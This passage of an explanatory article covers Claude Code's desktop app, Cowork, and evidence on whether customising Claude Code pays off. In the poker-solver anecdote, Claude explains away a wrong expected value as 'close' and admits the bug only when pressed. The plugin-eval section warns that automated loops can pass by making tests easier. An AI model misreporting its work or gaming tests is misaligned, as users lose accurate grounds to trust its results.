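3. The user starts a session to add discounts. The app creates a git worktree for it, in a folder such as `~/.claude-worktrees/hall-bookings/discounts/`.
4. The app copies certain private files into the worktree, if the project has a list of them.
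5. Claude makes its changes there. The user reviews them as diffs, which show the lines added and removed, and merges the branch when satisfied.

From the start, the desktop app gave each session its own git worktree, which terminal users had to set up by hand. The terminal version didn't get built-in worktrees until 20 and 21 February, according to VibecodedThis. The app created worktrees only for git repositories, so two sessions in an ordinary folder could overwrite each other's work. On Windows computers with ARM processors, the app could only run cloud sessions.

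The app used its own copy of Claude Code even if the user had installed the terminal version. It updated this copy automatically and removed old ones. According to CometAPI, Anthropic favoured stability in the app, so new features could reach the terminal first. A user who updated the terminal version to get a change in 2.1.0 might still not have had that change in the app.

The separate copy could also break by itself. Anthropic's *Desktop changelog* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the app began detecting damaged copies and downloading them again, and Anthropic fixed a fault that had stopped local sessions from starting after such damage.

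### Copying ignored files with .worktreeinclude

The private settings missing from a new worktree are often in a file called `.env`, which programmers list in `.gitignore` so that git ignores it. Without `.env`, the village hall site might not even start, and Claude couldn't test its changes. A file called `.worktreeinclude` in the project's folder gave the app a list of what to copy. This one is a shortened version of CometAPI's example:

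```
.env
.env.local
**/.claude/settings.local.json
```

The last line covers a file that holds one person's settings for one project, which can include permission rules. If the file were missing from the worktree, Claude might ask again about commands the user had approved.

The app copied a file only if it matched a line in `.worktreeinclude` and git ignored it. This kept the app from copying tracked files, which git had already put in the worktree. But if the user had just written `prices-draft.csv` and had neither committed it nor told git to ignore it, the new session wouldn't have the file, even if `.worktreeinclude` listed it.

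Each session also copies the passwords in `.env` into another folder, so it makes sense to list only the files a session needs and to delete finished worktrees.

The app also read the user's PATH, the list of folders where the computer looks for commands, from their terminal configuration so that Claude could run programs such as `uv` or `npm`. Until a fix on 28 April, it read the PATH in the wrong format for people who used fish, an alternative command-line program, so Claude may have failed to find tools that worked in their terminal. Users could enter other variables, such as a service's access key, in the app's settings.

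### What carried over from the terminal

Neither January source lists which parts of a terminal setup worked in the app, but CLAUDE.md, skills, hooks and permission rules probably carried over to local sessions. The app ran Claude Code itself, which reads its instructions and settings from disk, and there would have been little reason to copy `settings.local.json` into a worktree if the app ignored it. Plugins did not fully carry over.

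Anthropic's *Desktop application* documentation, as of September 2026, confirms most of this for the current version. The Code tab and the terminal use the same CLAUDE.md files, settings, hooks and skills. A user can run both at once, even on the same project, but each keeps its own session history.

Claude Desktop lists the MCP servers for its chat feature in `claude_desktop_config.json`. The terminal never reads this file, but as of September, local sessions in the Code tab load servers from both it and the terminal's files. If a server with the same name is defined in both places, the Code tab uses the definition in the chat file.

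Suppose the village hall developer added `hall-calendar` to the chat feature with last year's calendar, and later set it up correctly in the project's `.mcp.json`. With the same project open, Claude would find the right free Saturdays in the terminal but look at last year's in the Code tab. When the two give different answers, a duplicate name is the first thing to check for.

What carries over also depends on where the session runs. An SSH session, the third kind in this table, runs on another computer that the user manages, such as a company server:

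| As of September 2026 | Local session | SSH session | Cloud session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal skills | From the user's computer | From the remote computer | From the user's claude.ai account |
| Plugins | Yes | Yes | Only if the project's settings list them or the user enables them for the account |
| Adding a connector, an MCP server with a graphical setup, from the prompt box | Yes | Yes | No |

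A user can carefully configure Claude Code on a laptop, then start a cloud session from the same Claude Desktop window and find much of that setup missing.

### Friendlier than the terminal, with three gaps

Mowshowitz called the desktop version "a bit friendlier than the terminal" and wrote that some people liked it a lot more. In "Claude Codes" he wrote that he used the terminal himself because he thought he should get good at it before rejecting it, though he found editing his prompts there annoying. Willison liked that the app showed him the images Claude was looking at.

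Mowshowitz then wrote that "the web interface" still lacked some functions for advanced users. Even after some configuration, Daniel San missed being able to manage branches, create a new repository folder through "new", and import plugins from marketplaces.

It is unclear which interface San was using. The remark directly follows the recommendation of Claude Desktop, which suggests the app, but the app could also start cloud sessions, and the same sessions were available on the website. Mowshowitz also used "the web interface" loosely elsewhere in the post, contrasting it with the terminal as if those were the only two ways to use Claude Code. Because of this ambiguity, each of the three gaps has to be checked separately.

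The plugin gap applied to the desktop app. When Anthropic redesigned the app in April, it announced that the app "now has parity with CLI plugins" (the CLI is the terminal version), which implies that it didn't before. The gap almost certainly applied to cloud sessions too, since they still had no plugin browser in September.

The complaint about repository folders makes most sense if it refers to the app. A website can't directly create a folder on the user's disk, but an app that works on local folders could reasonably offer a button for it. CometAPI describes opening a folder or copying an existing repository, but not creating one. Users could work around this by making the folder and running `git init` in a terminal, but those who chose the app often did so to avoid the terminal.

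San's point about branches is the hardest to interpret. The app automatically made a branch for each session. CometAPI also mentions picking a target branch, but in a passage where it is unsure of the button's name. San may have wanted to switch, rename or delete branches, or he may have been writing about cloud sessions. Overall, he was most likely describing the graphical interface that the app and the website largely shared, and at least the plugin gap probably affected both.

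### Claude Cowork

In mid-January, Anthropic released a second graphical agent, Claude Cowork, which is meant for people who don't program. It works on files in folders the user chooses, and at first it ran only on Macs. Anthropic built it with Claude Code in a week and a half.

Wolpers (2026), in *Claude Cowork*, welcomed Cowork on 14 January as an agent that no longer required coding skills. Mowshowitz collected other early reactions in *Claude Coworks*. Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a podcast, gave Cowork 320 transcripts and asked for the ten most important themes and the ten most counterintuitive truths, which took 15 minutes. John Wittle wrote that his mother was enthusiastic about using it, after having trouble with Claude Desktop and a separate MCP server. These are first impressions, but Wittle's suggests that a graphical window alone hadn't been enough for her.

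In a review quoted in *Claude Codes #3*, Dean Ball thought Cowork was probably better than Claude Code for many users simply because of its interface. He particularly liked being able to comment on an item in Claude's to-do list while Claude was working, which is hard to offer in a terminal. But he kept using Claude Code because Opus seemed more capable there. He didn't know whether this was due to a better harness, looser restrictions or both.

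Ball compared Cowork with the terminal, so his review doesn't show that Cowork was easier than the Code tab. He also had the impression that the model was more capable in Claude Code, but this was one person's view and wasn't based on a matched test. Still, it gave programmers who wanted a graphical interface a reason to try the Code tab first, because the tab ran Claude Code's own harness.

To move his work to Cowork, Tomasz Tunguz asked it to read the folder of scripts he had built with Claude Code. After eleven steps, it could do everything he had done the day before. He concluded that his tools were no longer tied to one application. That is true of scripts, which any agent can read and run, but his report doesn't show that hooks or permission rules would transfer the same way. He also found that Cowork was slow and crashed twice on startup. It changed the authorization settings of his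 Claude Code installation too, so anyone trying both on a work computer would have been wise to check those settings afterwards.

Claude Code and Cowork have since become neighbouring tabs in the same app. As of September, Cowork takes its skills, plugins and connectors from the user's claude.ai account rather than the `~/.claude` folder. Personal skills that a terminal user keeps in that folder are therefore available in a local Code session but not automatically in Cowork. Dispatch, a feature that takes requests from a phone, sends programming tasks to the Code tab and keeps research, documents and spreadsheets in Cowork.

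### Previews and reviews in February

The first large additions after January let Claude check more of its own work inside the desktop app. According to Anthropic's *Bringing automated preview, review, and merge to Claude Code on desktop*, Claude could start a web application, view it in the desktop app's window, read its error messages and keep fixing problems. The user could also click on part of the page to give feedback on it.

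For the village hall site, this lets Claude open the booking form after adding a discount field and see that the field hides the price. In January, terminal users could get the same check with one of the browser tools, but they had to set it up. By September the app ran it after every edit unless the user turned it off, in line with Cherny's advice to give Claude a way to verify its work.

A "Review code" button had Claude examine the changes and comment beside the relevant lines. According to the current documentation, this review covers only serious problems, such as code that won't compile, clear logic errors and security holes, so it wouldn't address the January complaint that Claude's code was correct but too long.

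The app could also watch a pull request on GitHub, with options to try to fix any failed checks and to merge the change once all the checks passed. With both options on, a change could reach the main branch without anyone having read it, so safety depended on how good the checks were.

Sessions also became easier to move. In January, version 2.1.0 added `/teleport`, which moved a session to the website. From February, typing `/desktop` in a terminal session opened it in the app with its conversation intact, and a button sent a local desktop session to the cloud.

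### The April redesign

On 14 April Anthropic released a new version of the Code tab, designed for people who run many sessions at once. A sidebar listed every active and recent session, which users could sort by project or filter by status. MacRumors' *Anthropic Rebuilds Claude Code Desktop App Around Parallel Sessions* (2026) also describes a built-in terminal, a file editor, and a "side chat" for asking a question about a running task without adding to its conversation.

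The sidebar does much the same job as Cherny's numbered tabs, but users don't have to remember which number is which. mejba.me's *Claude Code desktop redesign routines* (2026) is by a developer who had kept four terminal windows open for most of the year and often forgot which one held the deployment script. He closed them all on the day of the release, but he wrote in his initial excitement, too early to show whether he went back to them.

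The most important change for San's list was plugin support. In *Riprogettare Claude Code su desktop per gli agenti paralleli*, an Italian-titled copy of the announcement, Anthropic promised that plugins would work in the app exactly as they did in the terminal, whether the user or an organisation had installed them. They were not completely reliable at first, and on 8 May Anthropic fixed one fault that made locally installed plugins disappear from sessions and another that let one faulty plugin stop the rest from reaching an SSH session.

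By September, San's three complaints stood as follows:

| What San missed in January | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Managing branches | Mostly met. Cloud sessions have a branch selector for each repository, and local sessions have a terminal for any git command |
| Creating a repository folder through "new" | Not clearly met. The documentation describes selecting a folder, not creating a repository |
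| Importing plugins from marketplaces | Met for local and SSH sessions, through a plugin browser. Cloud sessions still lack the browser |

The built-in terminal is a slightly awkward answer to the first complaint, since some people chose the app to avoid using a terminal. Users can also ask Claude to handle the branches, or to create a folder and turn it into a repository.

Since 5 May, sessions have started in the user's home folder unless they choose another. This is convenient for creating a new project, but Claude can read files in the session's folder without asking, and the home folder contains most of a person's documents. It is better to create the project's folder first and select that.

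### What still needs the terminal

In July, the app's built-in browser began opening outside websites, according to Anthropic's *Week 28 · July 6–10, 2026* (2026). This browser has none of the user's saved logins, so it suits reading documentation and testing, while the Chrome extension is still the way to have Claude use a logged-in account. The app also shows how full the context window is, which was the main reason to install Claude HUD in January.

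Much of Cherny's January setup now works in the Code tab, including the shared CLAUDE.md, the formatting hook and the list of approved commands. The `/permissions` command he used doesn't work there, so users have to edit the list in the settings file. The tab also lacks agent teams and the `dontAsk` mode he used for long tasks.

The app can't run Claude from a script either, which rules out the original one-line Ralph loop. Anthropic recommends the terminal for scripting and automation, and the app for managing parallel sessions and reviewing changes visually. Someone who needs both can use one set of configuration files for the two programs, provided the names of their MCP servers don't clash.

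## Whether customising Claude Code paid off

Whether customisation was worth it can mean three things: whether Claude Code helped at all, whether a customised setup helped more than the standard one, and whether the gain exceeded the time spent on the setup. Someone can get a lot out of Claude Code and still gain too little from customising it to justify the time.

There is reasonable evidence that Claude Code itself helped. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and estimated the value of each task by comparing it with freelance job postings. The estimated value of the typical task rose by about 25% over those months. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the product, and a task's market price is weak evidence of how well Claude did it. But users spent an average of 20 hours a week using the tool, which would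 be strange if it mostly wasted their time.

### Mowshowitz's ten minutes a day

Zvi Mowshowitz reported both benefits and drawbacks from customising Claude Code. His main project was a Chrome extension for publishing his newsletter. It builds a table of contents with working links, removes empty sections, and copies the finished post to WordPress and X. It also turns a post on X into a formatted quotation with a link to the original.

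He had already built some of this in Cursor, an AI code editor, using earlier models and a lot of manual fixing, but got stuck. He got stuck again with Google's Antigravity and Gemini 3. With Claude Code and Opus 4.5, new features usually worked on the first or second try. He estimated that the extension saved him about ten minutes a day and said it was the only reason he could post his articles on X.

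In the same post, he wrote that Claude Code was still "net negative for my observed output", because he was spending so much time organising things and laying groundwork. He expected that to change.

These statements are compatible because the extension is a program that Claude Code wrote, and it would save the same ten minutes even if he had never configured Claude Code. The groundwork included his notes, his email and a searchable archive of his writing. His account is good evidence that Claude Code helped him, but weak early evidence that the groundwork wasn't worth the time.

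He had less success with a second project, rebuilding Aikido, his old system for handicapping (estimating the odds in contests). Claude quickly found and downloaded the data, which used to be a lot of work, and produced something that "kind of worked", but then too many details went wrong. He blamed himself for not supervising Claude closely enough, and planned to find the original program on an old computer for Claude to start from.

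### How long a setup takes to repay

Mowshowitz didn't say how many hours he had spent. At ten minutes a day, each hour takes six days of use to earn back:

| Time spent | Used every day | Used five days a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 30 days | 6 weeks |
| 10 hours | 60 days | 12 weeks |
| 20 hours | 120 days | 24 weeks |
| 40 hours | 240 days | 48 weeks |

Daily use saves about 61 hours a year, so a project that takes longer than that needs another justification, such as being able to post on X at all.

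Maintenance and sharing both make a big difference to how quickly users recover the time they spend on a setup. If a setup takes 20 hours to build and saves ten minutes a day, one person recovers that time in 17 weeks, or 30 weeks if repairs take half an hour a week. Ten colleagues who each save ten minutes a day from the same setup recover it in 12 days. This is a good argument for a team's shared commands and CLAUDE.md, but it doesn't apply to someone working alone.

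A customisation also has to save as much time as it took to make before Anthropic builds the same thing into the product. Someone who wrote a script for git worktrees in mid-January had about five weeks before the terminal version could create them itself. If the script saved ten minutes each working day, it would have saved about four hours by then.

### A sceptic's two reports

One LessWrong commenter wrote that the enthusiastic accounts of Opus 4.5 seemed completely unlike their own experience. The commenter was building a note-taking app from scratch, with precise ideas about how it should work. They had tried the advice on X, including a detailed specification, a step-by-step plan and writing tests first. They had also tried the opposite, giving Claude a minimal description and letting it take the lead. Neither approach worked, and they had seen almost no improvement since August. They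 guessed that most of what subagents, skills, hooks and MCP offer would not be very useful for serious projects.

Another programmer replied that Opus 4.5 had been a clear step up in a codebase of a million lines. Agents now made 80% to 90% of their changes, and for the first time using them was worth the effort. The programmer agreed that "can do anything" was an exaggeration. Most of their work was refactoring existing code, where the right answer is known, unlike in a new app.

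Eight days later, the first commenter posted an update: "Very useful (or maybe I'm also deluding myself), very hard to use". Asking Opus 4.5 about libraries and design was definitely speeding them up, but they were less sure about letting Claude Code write the code. They found it could handle a complicated algorithm on well-defined data, or pass simple data through a complicated program, but they couldn't trust it to do both at once.

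Their main complaint was that Claude left clutter in the codebase nearly every time it worked on it, such as an unnecessary function, a safeguard against an impossible situation or the remains of a failed fix. Asking Claude to tidy up didn't solve this, so a person had to clean up the code regularly. If Claude went badly wrong, they advised discarding its changes and dividing the task into smaller pieces. They were confident of a gain on short projects but didn't know whether there would be one on projects lasting a month or more.

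Two other commenters reported similar experiences, and one said this view was very rare on social media. That fits the suspicion that disappointed users mostly stayed quiet, though three commenters are too few to show how many there were.

Part of the update was soon out of date, because the commenter thought Claude Code could do perhaps twenty minutes of a programmer's work by itself. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) gave Claude Code with Opus 5.5 a set of 45 repair tasks rated as taking a person at least an hour, and it completed 36 or 37 of them in each of three runs. But these were separate tasks in established projects, so the result doesn't show whether a codebase would still be in good condition after months of such changes.

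### The poker solver that was $7 out

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who spent six years working on poker programs for his doctorate, built a solver over the holidays for the river, the last betting round in hold'em. He made one version with Codex and another with Claude Code. Both tools let him try ideas much faster, but he felt he couldn't fully trust either.

As a check, Brown asked Claude Code for the expected value of always folding when the player already has $100 in the pot. The answer has to be −$100, because the player loses that money whatever the cards, but Claude's program gave −$93. When Brown said this was odd, Claude reassured him that $93 was close to $100.

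The error arose because the program didn't properly account for blockers, the cards in one player's hand that the opponent therefore can't hold. By the river, any two-card hand rules out 91 of the 1,081 hands the opponent could otherwise hold, or about 8%, so an error of 7% is roughly what this mistake would produce. Claude acknowledged the problem only after Brown suggested blockers as the cause.

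Codex made different mistakes and was not much better about admitting them. Neither tool could build the graphical interface he wanted after about a dozen attempts. But Codex's optimised version ran six times as fast as Claude Code's.

Brown thought few other people could have finished the solver this way. A hook could have run his folding test after every edit, and Claude would then have had to deal with a failed check instead of explaining away a number. But somebody had to know that the test existed and that −$93 was wrong. The hook would have taken a few minutes to write, and its value would have come from Brown's knowledge of poker.

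### Systems built for their own sake

Nabeel Qureshi liked seeing people use Claude Code for things other than programming, but some of it reminded him of the craze for note-taking apps such as Roam Research. He wrote that having a model sort folders or work through old notes feels productive but doesn't produce anything valuable. Ben Springwater thought 90% of the posts he saw on X were about creating systems for systems' sake. He admitted that his life might be too simple to need a system, but he had seen very few uses that were more than demonstrations.

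Some users joked about how little their own customising achieved. *Claude Codes #3* quotes a user called near, who described men who go on a weekend Claude Code bender and have "nothing to show for it but a 'more optimized claude setup'". Another user, palcu, reported spending an hour adjusting a single settings file.

That hour may have been worthwhile. If it removed ten five-second approval prompts a day, it would have saved an hour after 72 days, or after about two years if it removed only one a day.

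Mowshowitz's advice was to build each piece only when a real task needs it. People who optimise a setup before using it don't know what it lacks, so they can easily spend the time on the wrong thing. He was less critical of organising files and notes, which he thought was at least a good excuse to learn the tool. That is a fair reason to spend a first weekend organising, but it gets weaker with each further weekend.

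When someone asked whether the people spending thousands on Claude Code had shipped anything of note, Jeffrey Emanuel, one of the enthusiasts, answered that in eight weeks he had released a tremendous amount of software, used by many thousands of people. Elsewhere he said he felt he was "single-handedly outproducing companies with 1,000+ developers", using nine Claude Max accounts and four ChatGPT Pro accounts. The number of users is the more meaningful claim, since anyone could in principle check it. The comparison with companies depends on what he counts as output, and counting volume of code would make his look larger. Neither claim shows how much of the result came from his setup rather than his skill, long hours and thirteen subscriptions.

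A user called deepfates rejected the question, arguing that software no longer has to be shipped and only has to be useful to the person who made it. Mowshowitz's extension, for example, would be a poor commercial product, but it saves him time every day.

This answers people who judge the tool only by released products, but not Springwater, who complained that many of these systems weren't useful even to their owners. A program with one user can make up for the time spent building it only by saving that user's time, so small savings matter more, and it is easier to spend too long on it.

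### Tane's written plan

Other users put their effort into how they worked with Claude and left the tool mostly alone. Boris Tane, a developer who had used Claude Code as his main tool for about nine months, described his method on 10 February. Tane (2026), in *How I Use Claude Code*, dismissed setups that string together Ralph loops and MCP servers as a mess that falls apart on anything non-trivial. His rule is that Claude writes no code until he has approved a written plan:

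1. Claude reads the relevant part of the codebase closely and writes its findings in `research.md`. Tane corrects any misunderstanding there.
2. Claude writes `plan.md`, with the approach, the files to change and samples of the code.
3. Tane adds notes in the plan itself. One might be two words, such as "not optional" beside a setting, and another might reject a whole section. Claude revises the plan, with an explicit instruction not to implement it yet. They repeat this one to six times.
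4. Claude adds a detailed task list, then carries out the whole plan, ticking off tasks and checking the code for type errors as it goes.
5. Tane tests the result and sends short corrections. If the approach is wrong, he discards the changes and asks for something smaller.

In Tane's experience, the worst mistakes are changes that work by themselves but ignore other parts of the system, such as an existing cache. A person can spot these in a plan within minutes, whereas Claude might otherwise build on one for 15 minutes before anyone noticed. The plan also survives compaction, so Tane does everything in one long session and doesn't worry about the context window.

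His method takes almost no effort to set up but needs his attention on every task, so he has no upfront effort to recoup, and the time he saves doesn't grow with use. He still customises a little, reusing nearly the same implementation prompt in every session, which is what slash commands are for.

The LessWrong commenter's experience seems to count against Tane's method, since the commenter also started from a detailed specification and a step-by-step plan. The difference may be that Tane mostly adds features to an existing product, where he can tell Claude to make a new table look like the users table, while the commenter was building a new app with no existing table to copy. The commenter also doesn't mention rounds of written corrections. Tane's method plausibly helps, but he doesn't compare results with and without it, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

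### Why the January reports can't separate setup from model

Most people who praised their setups in January had also just changed models. Willison attributed the improvement to the November models, and Interconnects reported a meaningful improvement even for someone who had used coding agents heavily for six to nine months. *November Inflection* (2026), on Martin Fowler's website, credits both Opus 4.5 and the Claude Code harness. Claude Code was also changing every week, and many users had just had their first free days to practise with it.

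Measuring the effect of a setup requires changing the setup while keeping the model the same. The typical January post changed both, comparing an older model in a plain setup with Opus 4.5 in an elaborate one, so the improvement it reported could have come entirely from the new model. Cherny's plain setup is weak evidence that it did, but he is an unusual user.

Even Mowshowitz's comparison on his own extension has this problem, because he changed both the model and the program around it. Oliver Habryka asked why anyone would choose Claude Code over Cursor when both offered the same model. Someone called Henry suggested that Anthropic now trained its models specifically to work in Claude Code. If so, the effects of the model and the tool can't simply be added.

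The programmer Dan Abramov complained on 4 January that it was hard to tell which developers of AI workflow tools were in touch with reality and which lived in "fantasyland". Readers had no measurements to go by that month, though some appeared later in the year.

### Add-on setups compared with plain Claude Code

The most direct comparison is an open benchmark whose first round appeared in April. In *AI Coding Tool Benchmark*, Tran (2026) compared plain Claude Code with eight popular add-on setups, all running Opus 4.6. Each setup built a feature, fixed a bug and refactored code in one company's TypeScript codebase. Three AI models scored the results out of 200 without knowing which setup had produced them. A second round in May, *Eight Claude Code setups, three tasks, five judges* (2026), used Opus 4.7, seven add-on setups and five judges.

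| Task | Plain Claude Code, April | Best add-on setup, April | Plain's rank in April | Plain's rank in May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 121.5 | 125.1 | 5th of 9 | 3rd of 8 |
| Bug fix | 174.8 | 180.9 | 3rd of 9 | In the top 3 of 8 |
| Refactor | 160.3 | 163.2 | 5th of 9 | 1st of 8 |

In April, the best add-on setup led plain Claude Code by at most about six points out of 200, and a different setup led on each task. Tran calls the top four setups overall, including the plain one, a statistical tie. But his figures for the bug fix put the leader, a large skill collection called Everything Claude Code, slightly but clearly above plain Claude Code. Each setup attempted the bug fix only twice, though, and the judges scored those two attempts repeatedly. The repeated scores show how consistent the judges were, but they are little help in predicting how a third attempt would have gone.

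The rankings also changed a lot between April and May. BMAD, a method with several specialised agents, fell from first to fifth on the feature, according to the equal-weight scores in *Feature Cohort* (2026). Everything Claude Code ranked first in May with 152.8 points, against 148.3 for plain Claude Code. The models, judges and add-on versions had changed too, but that much movement suggests that many of the differences were noise.

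Plain Claude Code was the fastest on all three tasks in May. Session logs show that the add-ons' special features often didn't run, which helps explain why they gained so little. BMAD and another multi-agent setup started almost no subagents on the bug fix or the refactor. Oh My Claudecode, which coordinates several agents, read its own instruction files about 17 times per attempt at the feature task.

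All this is decent evidence against installing a large general-purpose package to get better code. It doesn't cover a setup built up for a particular project, with its own commands and a record of past mistakes. It also comes from only one codebase, rated by AI judges whose scores differed by 30 points or more on the overall scale.

Two smaller comparisons found gains from giving Claude information it lacked. *LH-Bench* (2026) tested Claude Code with and without an expert-written skill on three tasks that turn designs into web code. With the skill, Claude Code scored 0.15 points higher on a five-point scale and cost 42% less, though the paper treats these few runs as only suggestive. *Context-Augmented Code Generation* (2026) reports that Brief, a tool that supplies a company's product decisions, improved compliance with those decisions by 49%. But the version with Brief also wrote a specification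 before coding and had 30 minutes instead of 5. The improvement could have come from the planning, which would support Tane more than Brief.

### Changing the whole harness

Liu and Han tested replacing Claude Code itself, a much larger change than any user's configuration. They ran seven models in Claude Code, in its rival OpenCode, and in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single tool for running commands and doesn't manage the context window. They also repeated runs with nothing changed to see how much results vary by chance.

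On the 45 hard tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning one harness. Opus 5.5 completed 36 or 37 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 mostly easier tasks, Claude Code had a small lead, with 95.1% against 93.1% and 93.4% for the other two. Changing the model mattered far more. In Claude Code, the weakest of the seven models completed 10 or 11 of the 45 hard tasks.

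This makes it more likely that Opus 4.5, rather than users' hooks, produced most of the improvement people felt in January. Liu and Han also cite a study of one harness in which 35 consecutive releases, with the model held fixed, brought no significant gain and nearly doubled token use.

The evidence is indirect. Automatic tests scored the results, as in the ETH Zurich study of instruction files, and those tests couldn't measure the value of a customisation that posts to Slack, enforces house style or prevents a deletion.

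### Testing a plugin against a baseline

Anthropic has gradually given users ways to measure whether their customisations help. *Improving skill-creator* describes an update that let authors test their skills, which Anthropic used to make Claude better at loading five of six public skills at the right time. In the week of 7 September 2026, Anthropic added a test for whole plugins. According to *What's new* (2026), the command `claude plugin eval` runs a plugin on a set of test cases, scores the results and compares them with a baseline without the plugin.

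For the invented `hall-tools` plugin, a test would go roughly like this:

1. The developer runs `claude plugin eval init`. Claude Code drafts some cases and graders, which are the checks that score each result.
2. The developer corrects the drafts. One case could ask for a new hire price from April, with a grader that checks whether the old price is still there for existing invoices.
3. The developer runs `claude plugin eval`, which scores Claude's work with the plugin and without it.
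4. If Claude keeps the old price both times, the plugin adds nothing on that case. If it keeps the price only with the plugin, the skill is probably doing its job.

This comparison keeps the model the same and changes only the plugin, which the January posts did not do. Its result depends on the test cases, and a developer who writes them with the plugin in mind will tend to pick tasks where it helps. *coding harness plugins are agentic systems*, a developer's account of building similar tests, warns that if the improvement is also automated, a loop that can edit both the plugin and its tests can raise the score by making the tests easier.

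Small effects also take many runs to detect. To reliably detect an improvement from 70% to 80%, a developer would need about 300 runs with the plugin and 300 without. An improvement from 20% to 80% would take about a dozen of each. This also limits the exercise in Anthropic's *How we Claude Code* (2026), a May workshop where participants did one task with a stock setup and again with a tuned one.

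Users can test a complete personal setup with `--safe-mode`, added in June, which starts Claude Code with every customisation turned off. It is meant for troubleshooting, but users can also give Claude the same few real tasks with and without it and compare the results. Since early September, the `/skill-doctor` command has shown how much context each skill takes up and how often Claude uses it, so users can easily find skills to delete. These tools don't record the hours spent on a setup, so users who want to know whether it was worth the time have to track those hours themselves.
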